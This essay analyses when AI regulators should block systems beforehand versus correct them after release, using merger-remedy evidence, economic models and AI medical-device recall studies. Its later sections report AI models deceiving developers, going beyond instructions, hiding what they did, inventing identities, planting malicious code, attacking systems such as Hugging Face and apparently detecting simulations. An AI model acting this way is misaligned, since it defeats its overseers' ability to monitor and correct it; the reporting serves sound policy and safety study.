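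The equivalent for AI is to leave a system running but forbid the harmful use, as Michigan did with MiDAS. A regulator could let a bank keep using a model to draft letters but not to reject loans, or require a person to check each rejection. Such an order costs the bank less than removing the model, so the bank has less reason to fight it and the harm may end sooner.

Elzinga found that orders about how a merged company should behave were ineffective, and Evanston's hospitals had separate negotiating teams but the same owner. Those orders required a company to act against its own interest year after year, whereas the Reno order only removed a restriction so the doctors could decide for themselves. An AI order that limits a profitable use is closer to the type that failed. A company could satisfy a rule about human review with an employee who approves every rejection in two seconds, which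 would protect no one, so the regulator would have to keep checking records or testing the system.

New terms do little for published weights, since the people most likely to cause harm can ignore them.

### When the regulator is wrong

Even if AI shared every cause of failure with mergers, the case for regulators acting earlier would also need the premise that stopping something harmless does less damage than letting something harmful through. Studies of merger remedies can't show this, because they follow deals that an agency had judged harmful. When an agency blocks a harmless merger by mistake, there is no divested business for researchers to study.

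Bad mergers usually harm customers by raising prices and reducing choice. Prices can fall again later, but some mergers do worse harm. The US government sets most dialysis prices, so clinics compete for patients through the quality of their care. Wollmann found that after exempt acquisitions that greatly reduced local competition, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and the share who went into hospital rose by 4 points from 64%. Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) had objected that Wollmann's earlier work didn't show what unreported mergers did to competition, but in dialysis, at least, they seem to have led to more deaths.

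Harm from AI varies even more. A chatbot that flatters its users for four days probably harms most of them less than a lasting rise in grocery prices would, though it may seriously harm a few. A false accusation of fraud can break up a family. A model that helps someone shut down a hospital's computers may contribute to deaths. Whether a harm is permanent doesn't depend simply on whether it came from AI or a merger, so a regulator has to look at the particular use.

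EU law already does some of this. Under *Article 7* of the EU AI Act, before the Commission adds a use of AI to the high-risk list, it must consider, among other things, how easily the outcome can be corrected or reversed. Outcomes that damage health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible. The test is rightly based on what happened to people, not on how easily the developer can switch the model off. But it is blunt, because it treats a discriminatory refusal that a bank corrects the next morning the same as a fatal medical error.

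The EU code is more specific about large-scale risks. It describes a risk as difficult to reverse if the resulting changes last and would take "extraordinary effort, resources, or time" to repair. But it lists this as a contributing feature of systemic risk, not an essential one, so a harm can be systemic even if it is reversible.

Regulators can also be wrong to intervene, and that mistake is easier to undo with hosted AI than with mergers. Illumina and Grail stayed separate after the EU's highest court ruled against the Commission, whereas Fable 5's users had their model back in under three weeks. If an agency can reverse a mistaken suspension that easily, it can reasonably act on weaker evidence than it would need to break up a company. This is a reason to intervene quickly after release rather than to require permission beforehand.

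### What slow digital enforcement teaches

People who write about the slow regulation of the internet disagree about what it implies for AI. Many of them are discussing AI competition policy, which is about whether a few companies will control the chips, models or customers. AI safety policy is about whether the systems themselves will hurt people, and evidence about one may be of little use for the other.

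Advocates of early action on competition say that agencies waited too long to act against companies like Google and Facebook. In the European Commission, CMA, DOJ and FTC's *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (2024), the heads of the four agencies cited their experience with digital markets and promised to use their existing powers before risks became "entrenched or irreversible harms". They were mainly worried about large companies controlling scarce inputs, extending their power into AI, or using partnerships to absorb potential rivals. Tech Policy Press' *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies* attributes this alertness to regulators' regret at having let the big platforms buy many young companies.

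*When Move Fast and Break Things Breaks People*, by the campaign group Digital Citizens Alliance, applies a similar lesson to harm to people, which is closer to AI safety. The group compares the fines on social media companies to a $75 speeding ticket for a multi-millionaire, and expects AI companies to follow the same pattern. But penalties that were too small support heavier fines after the fact at least as well as they support earlier rules.

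Compass Lexecon's *A chance for early regulation to avoid the mistakes of the past?* (2026), an article about competition in AI markets, replies that early under-enforcement in digital markets "teaches us nothing about the risk of early over-enforcement". Compass Lexecon is an economics consultancy that advises companies in competition cases. Its logic is sound, because knowing that agencies acted too late against one set of companies doesn't show how often they would wrongly restrain another. Past delays do, however, provide evidence about the harm done by waiting, which a regulator has to weigh against the risk of over-enforcement.

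Compass Lexecon also argues that action after the fact need not be late, because agencies can use interim measures while they investigate. If one company comes to dominate an AI market, an agency could probably still order it to make its products work with those of its rivals. This is a reasonable case for patience in competition policy, but it doesn't apply to the safety of open-weight models. If a published model turned out to be good at attacking power grids, a later order about compatibility wouldn't help.

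The two policies can conflict. *GenAI and Antitrust* (2025), a law firm's article that urges agencies to "tread lightly", treats AI safety as a separate policy area that may affect competition. Publishing a model's weights, for example, lets smaller companies build on the model and weakens the largest developers' hold on the market, but it also makes the model impossible to recall. Someone who supports early intervention to keep AI markets open might therefore oppose early intervention to keep weights private.

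Critics of early rules for AI in general often cite Britain's Red Flag Acts. In 1865 Parliament required someone carrying a red flag to walk ahead of each self-propelled road vehicle, and it didn't free light vehicles from such rules until 1896. AEI, an American think tank, sees three dangers in regulating today's AI models as if they were older, simpler systems: society may lose new benefits, the rules may address the wrong harms, and people may change their behaviour in response. Lindsey (2026) discusses the Acts as regulation that caused unintended harm, alongside California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced models, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

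The Red Flag Acts show that a premature rule can last for decades, so the mistakes of early regulation aren't necessarily easy to correct. But one notorious law and a few slow antitrust cases are too little evidence to judge how often early or late rules fail. The government could also stop and inspect cars on the road at any time, so the comparison is more persuasive for hosted models than for published weights.

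Bougette and colleagues, who write about competition law, offer some support to both sides. They expect companies to respond to rules by inventing strategies the rules don't cover. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law that sets rules in advance for the largest online platforms, mostly targets conduct from past cases, and they think dominant companies are unlikely to use the same methods again. They generally favour acting in advance when the effects are well understood and acting afterwards when the effects are uncertain.

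They are less consistent about cases where effects are uncertain and enforcement is cheap. Their general scheme relies mainly on later action in such cases, but for partnerships between big technology companies and AI developers, they suggest acting in advance, perhaps even by prohibiting mergers, because the partnerships might shut out competitors for a long time. AI regulators will often face the same conflict between waiting for evidence and acting early to prevent permanent damage.

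## When does it pay to block first and when to correct later?

Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, mathematically model the choice between acting early and waiting for evidence. Their main example is Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, which the authorities had to judge by predicting how the merged company would behave. They also apply the model to environmental permits and suggest it for new drugs and complicated loans. The model suits AI systems whose effects become clear only in use.

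### Two periods and a reversal cost

Before the first period, the regulator either blocks the system or allows it. Blocking leaves everyone where they were, so its value is zero. If the regulator allows the system, society gains θ in the first period, which is all benefits, including the company's profit, minus all harms. θ can be negative, and nobody knows its value until the system is in use.

At the end of the first period everyone learns θ, and the regulator decides whether to undo the release. If it leaves the system running, society gains a further nθ, where n is the length of the second period relative to the first. If it undoes the release, society gains nothing more and loses k, the reversal cost.

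By the second decision, nothing can change the first period, so the regulator compares the future harm with k, the cost of stopping the system. It undoes the release only if nθ < −k, or θ < −k/n. With n = 3 and k = 6, the system has to do more than 2 units of harm per period before the regulator stops it. If it does only 1, the regulator leaves it running, because stopping it would cost 6 and prevent only 3 units of harm. With hindsight, the regulator should have blocked that system at the start.

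Now for the first decision. Let G(x) be the probability that θ is below x. The expected welfare from allowing the system is

W = E[θ] + n(1 − G(−k/n))E[θ | θ ≥ −k/n] − kG(−k/n).

E[θ] is the average result of the first period, when the regulator has to accept both good and bad systems. The middle term is the value of the second period, which counts only the systems worth keeping. The last term is the reversal cost multiplied by the probability of a reversal.

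If the system's expected net benefit, E[θ], is positive, the regulator should always allow it. The expected benefit would be positive even if the regulator never reversed a release, and it will reverse one only when that improves the outcome. Blocking can therefore be right only if the regulator expects the system to do harm on average. Even then, it may be better to allow the system, learn its effects, and keep it only if they are good. This chance to learn is worth less as the cost of reversal, k, rises, so blocking becomes the better choice once k passes a certain threshold.

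### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that θ is +2 with probability 0.6 and −4 with probability 0.4, and that n = 3. The first period is worth 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4 on average, so a regulator who considered only that period would block the system.

If the system is good, it brings another 6 in the second period, adding 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 to the expected total. If it is bad, leaving it running does 12 in harm, so the regulator will undo it whenever k is below 12, which subtracts 0.4k from the expected total. The total is then W = 3.2 − 0.4k, which falls to zero at k = 8. The regulator should block the system if k is above 8, but below 8 it should allow the system even if it expects harm, because the loss from undoing a bad one is small enough. From k = 12 upwards, the regulator would no longer undo anything, and W stays at −1.6.

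In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's basic model, the regulator can't learn anything before release, so the following extension is not theirs. Suppose the regulator can order a test that takes up the whole first period. The test passes every good system and catches half of the bad ones, and the regulator can't correct anything later. Good systems then contribute 3.6, as before. The probability that a system is bad and passes the test is 0.2, and each such system causes a loss of 12, so the expected loss is 2.4. The test is therefore worth 3.6 − 2.4 = 1.2, which is more than immediate release is worth when k is above 5.

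| Reversal cost | Possible illustration | Allow, then correct | Test first | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | A new hosted chatbot that few people depend on | **2.8** | 1.2 | 0 |
| k = 6 | A model that some companies have built into their products | 0.8 | **1.2** | 0 |
| k = 10 | A model that has replaced the staff who used to do the work | −0.8 | **1.2** | 0 |
| k = 12 | Published weights, for which reversal is no longer worth attempting | −1.6 | **1.2** | 0 |

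The illustrations show easier and harder reversals, but they are not estimates of what any real reversal would cost.

The test's value depends heavily on what share of bad systems it catches. If it caught only a quarter of them, it would be worth nothing, which is no better than blocking. A perfect test would be worth 3.6, more than immediate release even if reversal were free, because it would also avoid the harm in the first period.

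### What moves the threshold

In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model, the threshold for blocking rises when the second period is longer, because the regulator has more time to use what it has learned. In the example, increasing n from 3 to 5 raises the threshold from 8 to 14. Since n is the length of the second period relative to the first, detecting harm sooner also raises the threshold, by shortening the first period. A duty to report incidents quickly is therefore a partial substitute for blocking.

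Greater uncertainty also raises the threshold. Suppose a good system is worth +4 and a bad one −7. The average is still −0.4, but the threshold more than doubles, to 17. The regulator can keep the larger gains and cut off the larger losses, so it has more to gain from learning which kind of system it has. This holds only if the harm in the first period is limited. If a bad system did 20 units of harm before anyone could react, W would be −3.2 even if k were zero, so the regulator should block whatever k is. The same applies to a hosted model that helps someone cause a disaster in its first week, however quickly its developer can switch it off.

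The model also assumes that undoing a release ends all of the harm, which is often untrue of AI. If an order could end only half of the harm from a bad system, the threshold in the example would fall from 8 to 2. Cheap takedowns of published weights may therefore be worth having and still not justify allowing the release.

Regulators rarely know any of these numbers, and they don't learn θ all at once. *Regulation with Experimentation*, a related model that Ottaviani and Wickelgren describe, uses noisy information instead. A company pays for research before adoption, and a regulator may later withdraw the product if monitoring turns up enough bad news. This is closer to how medicines are regulated, and probably to how AI would be.

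### How companies react to the threat of reversal

So far the company has released its system whenever the regulator allowed it. But a company that might have to pay for a reversal could decide against a release that would be good for society.

Suppose a developer can earn 0.5 per period from a system that is worth +4 to society with probability 0.7 and −3 with probability 0.3, again with n = 3. If k is 6 and the developer has to pay it, its expected profit is 0.5 + 1.05 − 1.8 = −0.25, so it stays out of the market and society loses a release with an expected value of 8.5. If the regulator promised never to reverse the release, the developer would go ahead and society could expect 7.6. This is less than 8.5 because a bad system would stay in use, but much more than the zero society gets if the developer stays out.

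Ottaviani and Wickelgren would prefer to compensate the company, so that the regulator keeps the power to reverse without deterring useful projects. In this example, a payment just above 0.25 would be enough. The regulator could also promise to reverse only the worst outcomes, but outsiders would find it hard to check whether it kept that promise. Compensation has a drawback for AI, because a developer has less reason to make its system safe enough to avoid a recall if the state will pay for one. Ottaviani and Wickelgren's basic model leaves this out because the company in it can't affect how safe the activity is.

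There is some evidence that legal risk discourages innovation. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% when companies faced a possible extension of product liability. This suggests that the effect can be large, although the companies faced a threat of lawsuits rather than reversal, and the fall in patents doesn't show how many of the missing implants would have helped patients.

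Companies may also respond by raising k. When the European Commission reviewed the WhatsApp deal, it thought connecting the two services would be technically difficult. Facebook later integrated them substantially, and the Commission fined it for supplying inaccurate information. Ottaviani and Wickelgren prove that, under their assumptions, a company that can choose k will set it higher than is best for society, because a higher k makes the regulator less likely to step in. But the company also pays more if the regulator reverses the release anyway, so it has the most reason to raise k when a reversal is already unlikely.

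In the first worked example, a regulator that allowed a system at k = 6 would expect a gain of 0.8. If the company then raised k above 12, the regulator would expect a loss of 1.6. An AI developer could raise k by encouraging customers to build software that works only with its model or, much faster, by publishing the weights. Both raise k even though the developer may have ordinary reasons for them, such as making a better product or attracting users.

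A regulator can allow a release on condition that k stays low. The hold-separate agreement between the FTC and Otto Bock did this for a merger. For AI, the regulator could require a developer to keep its weights private during a trial period, or require customers to keep a working alternative. Gans suggests paying for research into several different AI architectures, so that an alternative exists if the dominant one proves harmful. Kwoka and Valletti's study of completed mergers suggests that acting early also helps.

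The threat of reversal can also improve a company's behaviour. If only the company knows how well the release is going, it may restrain itself to convince the regulator that the release is harmless, as a merged company might by keeping its prices low. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest that Facebook may have limited the forwarding of WhatsApp messages, which spread misinformation, partly to gain goodwill with policymakers. Such restraint is informative only if the company profits more when society benefits more. A developer whose most harmful product is also its most profitable would have a strong incentive to fake good behaviour.

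Each of these reactions reduces the number of reversals. The deterred company never releases anything, the well-behaved one gives the regulator no reason to act, and the entangled one makes its deployment too expensive to undo. The rarity of reversals is therefore poor evidence about whether the power to reverse deployments is useful.

Who pays k also matters. Ottaviani and Wickelgren assume that the company does, and that the regulator counts the company's losses as much as anyone else's. A regulator that cared only about consumers would undo every harmful release, whatever it cost the company, and would almost never block one beforehand. With integrated AI, much of the cost falls on customers such as hospitals and banks, so even a regulator that gave no weight to developers' losses would have to take k into account.

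### Liability instead of an order

The people a system harms can also sue after the fact, and the prospect of paying damages influences companies beforehand. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations that decide whether liability or safety regulation works better.

The choice between blocking first and correcting later depends partly on who knows more about the risk. Developers usually understand their own models better than officials do, which favours liability, because a developer that expects to pay for accidents can choose its own precautions. Officials may know more about hostile users or similar failures at other companies, which favours regulation.

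The choice also depends on whether the company could pay for the harm. A developer with $1 billion in assets has no more financial reason to prevent $100 billion of damage than $1 billion, because it can't lose more than it has. Liability is therefore weakest against the largest disasters. In a model of AI products, Chen et al. similarly find that extreme risks make full liability impractical, and that regulation limiting those risks can do better. For ordinary accidents, they find that making companies pay more than the actual harm can help, because it discourages them from giving AI systems too much autonomy.

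Companies may also escape being sued. A family wrongly accused of fraud may not know that an algorithm was involved, and the victim of a deepfake may never find out who made it. Those who do sue can wait years, as did people accused by Michigan's MiDAS system. Finally, administrative costs differ, because courts act only when something goes wrong, while a regulator has to check harmless systems too.

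Shavell's considerations favour liability for modest, traceable accidents whose victims can afford a lawyer, and advance checks for possible catastrophes and for small harms spread over many people. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk by the right amount, because regulators lack knowledge and some injurers escape paying, so using both is generally better.

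Later work on AI mostly agrees. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) found that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough alone. If testing is cheap, combining compulsory testing with liability comes close to the best possible outcome, even when developers can't pay for all the harm they cause. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that prevention has dominated the debate even though AI harms are hard to predict, because systems change with new data and behave differently in different settings. It discusses reforms that would make it easier for victims to win lawsuits, such as presuming that a system was defective unless the developer proves otherwise. These reforms would help when companies would otherwise escape lawsuits, but not when they can't pay damages.

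Insurance can turn liability into something like a check before release. An insurer that may have to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect the developer's safeguards and charge more if they are poor. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that insurers can do this only for harms the developer is liable for. If insurers turn out to be good at reducing a certain kind of harm, that is a reason to make developers liable for more of it.

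### Learning by waiting

In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model, a regulator that blocks a system learns nothing. Older research assumes instead that better information arrives while a decision is delayed. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, made this assumption in studying decisions that can cause permanent damage, such as whether to build on wild land. Delay in such cases has a "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

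With this kind of learning, waiting can be better even if the expected result of acting now is good. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights, and θ is +2 with probability 0.8 and −4 with probability 0.2. The average of θ is +0.8 per period, so with n = 3, publishing now is worth 3.2. If researchers will discover θ during the first period anyway, the regulator can wait and allow publication only if θ is +2. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8.

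If researchers were going to discover nothing, waiting would be worth only 2.4, the average value of a release that starts one period late. The difference between 4.8 and 2.4 is the quasi-option value. Waiting also sacrifices the first period's expected benefit of 0.8. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, accused another economist of confusing these two quantities. The ability to learn never has negative value, but waiting can still be a mistake if the early benefits are large enough.

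The same model should therefore be withheld if laboratory research will reveal its dangers, but released immediately if they will appear only in use. If the regulator could undo the release for less than 4, it should allow it immediately even while researchers are still studying the model.

Fisher and Hanemann regarded it as a question of fact whether information comes from going ahead with a project or from research that doesn't require it. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil, but biologists can study the medicinal uses of rare plants without anyone clearing the forest. They thought that environmental decisions were usually of the second kind. AI decisions can be of either kind. Experts can measure how well a model attacks software before release, but they would struggle to predict whether millions of people will become attached to a chatbot. Gans gives the example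 of schools, where AI may reduce students' motivation at first but later give them new ways to learn. A laboratory can't reproduce how teachers and students will adapt.

Even if a regulator can learn only from use, a little use may be enough. Fisher and Hanemann point out that a small development may reveal most of what there is to know. Businesses face a similar choice when they adopt AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares three options for a company that can't recover its implementation costs: full deployment, a pilot and waiting. A pilot costs less than full deployment, and the company learns how the technology suits its own work, which it can't learn by waiting. But a pilot preserves a real choice only if the company is prepared to stop. A company deciding for itself may also leave out harm to other people.

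### How fast should a whole economy adopt AI?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied learning by waiting to AI across the economy. In their model, a new technology's productivity grows faster than the old one's, but the new technology may eventually cause a disaster, and some sectors will then be unable to switch back. They suggest that secondary schools might be unable to switch back if language models turned out to harm learning. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so it is best to start with the sectors where the potential damage is lowest and add others gradually.

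They illustrate this with a technology that has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, the expected wait for the disaster is 20 years. Any sector using it has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back, and potential damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years, because years without a disaster lower the estimated risk only gradually. By their formula, the probability of an eventual disaster would still be about 8% after 20 years without one.

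If the technology improves faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for this surprising result. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay gives up little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits.

Acemoglu and Lensman stress that their numbers are very uncertain, so the 40 years is not a forecast or a recommended timetable. They also note that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse. Their more robust finding is that companies that bear only part of the damage will adopt too quickly, and sometimes in the wrong sectors first. A tax on use can correct this if it is higher in sectors where the damage to others is larger and reversal is less likely. If a government can't set a different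 tax for each sector, it can keep the technology out of the most dangerous ones until more is known.

Gans replies directly to Acemoglu and Lensman, who assume that society learns at the same speed however much AI it uses. Gans instead assumes that the chance of discovering a harm rises with use, and compares the best rate of early adoption with the best rate if nobody could learn anything.

| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
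|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Adopt more slowly if the outlook is good, faster if it is bad |
| In the laboratory | No change | Adopt more slowly if the outlook is good, no change if it is bad |

The outlook is good when the expected benefits exceed the expected damage. The surprising case is faster adoption when the outlook is bad and adoption is irreversible. Someone who expected harm and could learn nothing more would never adopt AI. But if limited use might show that it was safe, trying it could be worth the risk, provided the outlook was not too bad. This argument is reasonable for AI used by a school or an insurer, but much less so for a model that could cause a catastrophe even in limited use.

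*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in a model where society can't scale a technology back. It recommends a cap on how far a company may expand the technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The regulator doesn't need to set a minimum speed because, in the model, the company gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure, so whenever the company wants to slow down, society should want that too. The cap gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned. Of the rules that do so, it is the only one the regulator would never later have a reason to abandon.

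Real companies sometimes hold back a useful product to protect an older one, but the company in this model never does. The cap also requires someone to measure how far a technology has spread. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should enforce them, and they do not call for a halt. In June 2026 they judged that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. The next month OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

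In a newer version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler policy in which the regulator first decides whether a system can go straight to the public or needs a limited trial, then uses the trial's results to release or withdraw it. They prefer this to a tax because developers disagree about how dangerous their systems are, and the regulator can't see what each one believes. For an open-weight model, the trial has to finish before the developer publishes the weights.

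## How well do pre-deployment gates and staged releases work?

A check before release does little good if most harmful systems pass it. OpenAI's check worked in one case, at least by its own standard. On September 28, 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that the model scored poorly on OpenAI's tests of alignment, or how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers want. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its instructions to finish a task. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, reports that it also failed to tell people about things it had done or left undone.

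Because OpenAI stopped before the launch, it had no copies to retrieve and no customers to move to another model. But the decision came the day before its developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expects people to suspect a publicity stunt, but points out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the model did not quite meet a standard, which the company had set itself. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and making it persistent enough to get past difficulties. Under more commercial pressure, a company might accept more overreach. OpenAI also plans to build later versions on the same base model. If one of those passes the tests, OpenAI may have fixed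 the faults, or the model may have become better at hiding them.

OpenAI had released the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September after it passed the company's checks. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In the simulations, it invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and put malicious code into open-source projects. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might behave better in real use, although it also attacked targets it had described as real.

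### What outside reviewers can establish

An outside reviewer has less reason than the developer to want a model to pass. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. The reviewers work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

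The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much harm, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Developers have to make a safety argument again for every stronger model if it depends on the model's limited abilities.

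Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. The review also did not serve as a gate, because it appeared three months after the date the report covered and a worse verdict would not have stopped anyone from using the models.

METR has twice reviewed another section of Anthropic's reports, on models that automate research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR had much more access to private data for its review of the August report. It agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*,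 2026).

The reviewers thought the models were probably safe, but that nobody had shown this convincingly. Such models would fail a compulsory gate if the law required the developer to prove safety, but pass if it required the regulator to prove danger. The burden of proof could therefore matter more than the quality of the tests.

### The record of AI medical devices

Medical devices are the largest group of AI products that have had to pass a legal gate. In the United States, a company generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell one. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* describes how little evidence this permission can require. Most of the devices went through the 510(k) route, in which the maker has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one but does not have to run a trial with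 new patients.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) matched 950 of these devices to the FDA's recall records from November 2024. The study used FDA summaries to sort the devices into those with no reported clinical validation, those their makers had tested on existing patient data, and those with a prospective trial, which follows new patients.

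Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. After adjusting for company type, year and medical specialty, Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation as for those with it (plausible range 1.6 to 4.7).

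That figure covers recalls at any time. The study links missing validation to recalls and shows that many recalls come early, but it did not test whether unvalidated devices failed earlier than validated ones. The difference by type of company was even larger. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch quickly. Large companies may also have more customers to notice faults and more staff to report them, which would explain some of the difference without any difference in safety.

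A later study of 903 devices, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link between clinical studies and recalls. Companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But products that combined software with hardware had far more recalls than software alone, and adjusting for such differences narrowed the gap. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. The ranges around these estimates overlap so much that there may be no difference.

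By a rough estimate from the raw figures, a stricter gate might have cut the number of recalled devices from 43 to about 32. This assumes that the 218 devices without a study would have been recalled as rarely as those with one. The FDA would have had to hold back all 218 until their makers had done a study, although 201 of them were never recalled. The delay may be worthwhile for a device that could miss a cancer, but less so for one that sorts a doctor's waiting list.

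### Harms that appear only in use

Some harms are so rare that testers will probably miss them. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of every 100,000. Testers who try 10,000 conversations have about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous answers. If the public then has 100 million conversations a day with it, the chatbot will give about 1,000 dangerous answers a day. Testers would need around 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one. Software can run that many, but the conversations have to resemble real ones, and someone has to recognise the dangerous answer.

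People also use products in ways that nobody tested. Ren and colleagues found that the most commonly reported problems, affecting 12 of the 43 recalled devices, were with how people used the device, including failures to use it as the maker expected. A general-purpose model has many more possible uses than a scanner, and other companies can connect it to tools that did not exist when its developer tested it.

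Long exposure to AI can change its users. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics who had started using AI in some colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, the share of colonoscopies in which they found precancerous growths fell from 28% to 22%. Other changes at the clinics might explain some of the fall. But if AI did weaken the doctors' skills, a test of the software's accuracy would not have detected it, because the software was working well.

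Testers can also miss abilities that a model already has. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) considered it extremely likely that the evaluations of the time would overlook important threats or fail to bring out a model's full abilities. A criminal may spend months finding the right prompts, while a tester may have a week. Testers can partly make up for this if the developer gives them a version without safeguards or lets them train the model further.

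### Models kept for internal use

A gate on public release doesn't apply to a model that stays inside the company. The internal OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, would never have reached such a gate.

Companies can use a model extensively before releasing it. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed two unreleased successors to Mythos 5 in August, and that its staff were using the more capable one heavily to write software and automate engineering. Anthropic also raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low", partly because three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

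Safeguards that cover a model's customers may not cover its other users. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors. Testers who checked only the public product could have found its filters working and missed this gap.

Some companies now check models before internal use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models and describes a review before staff start using one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents inside their companies in early 2026. Both the review and the METR assessment are voluntary.

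A mandatory gate could apply from a model's first internal use, but developers have to run a model to test it. A workable rule would probably limit an untested model's access to things like the internet or the company's own code, and relax the limits as evidence comes in.

### Who can refuse a release now

Of the three largest AI jurisdictions, only China has a general approval requirement for chatbots offered to the public.

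| Jurisdiction | Requirements before release | Can officials refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | FDA permission for most medical devices; published safety frameworks and test results under California and New York law for the largest developers | Not for general-purpose models, except by stretching other powers, as in the June order against Fable 5 |
| European Union | Evaluation by the developer and notice to the Commission for the most capable models; checks on high-risk systems, mostly from December 2027 and often by the company itself | No advance approval of general-purpose models, though the Commission might try an interim measure |
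| China | A security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion | Yes |

The Chinese rules date from August 2023, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. The 2024 technical standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The first risk on the standard's list is content that violates "core socialist values". Because the gate mainly tests what a model will say, it is weak evidence of how well a gate would catch deception or hacking. The rules also exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public, leaving the same gap for internal models.

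In the United States, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed in June that developers publish regular risk reports and hire independent evaluators. In a later accord on superintelligence, the White House backed having evaluators inside companies, but it has not required companies to wait for the evaluators' approval.

### Amodei's proposal and its critics

Anthropic's chief executive wants Congress to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. The government would be able to block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

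Anthropic has started with a milder version. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It also delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. Amodei called this a substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Each company could more easily bear a compulsory wait if its competitors had to wait too.

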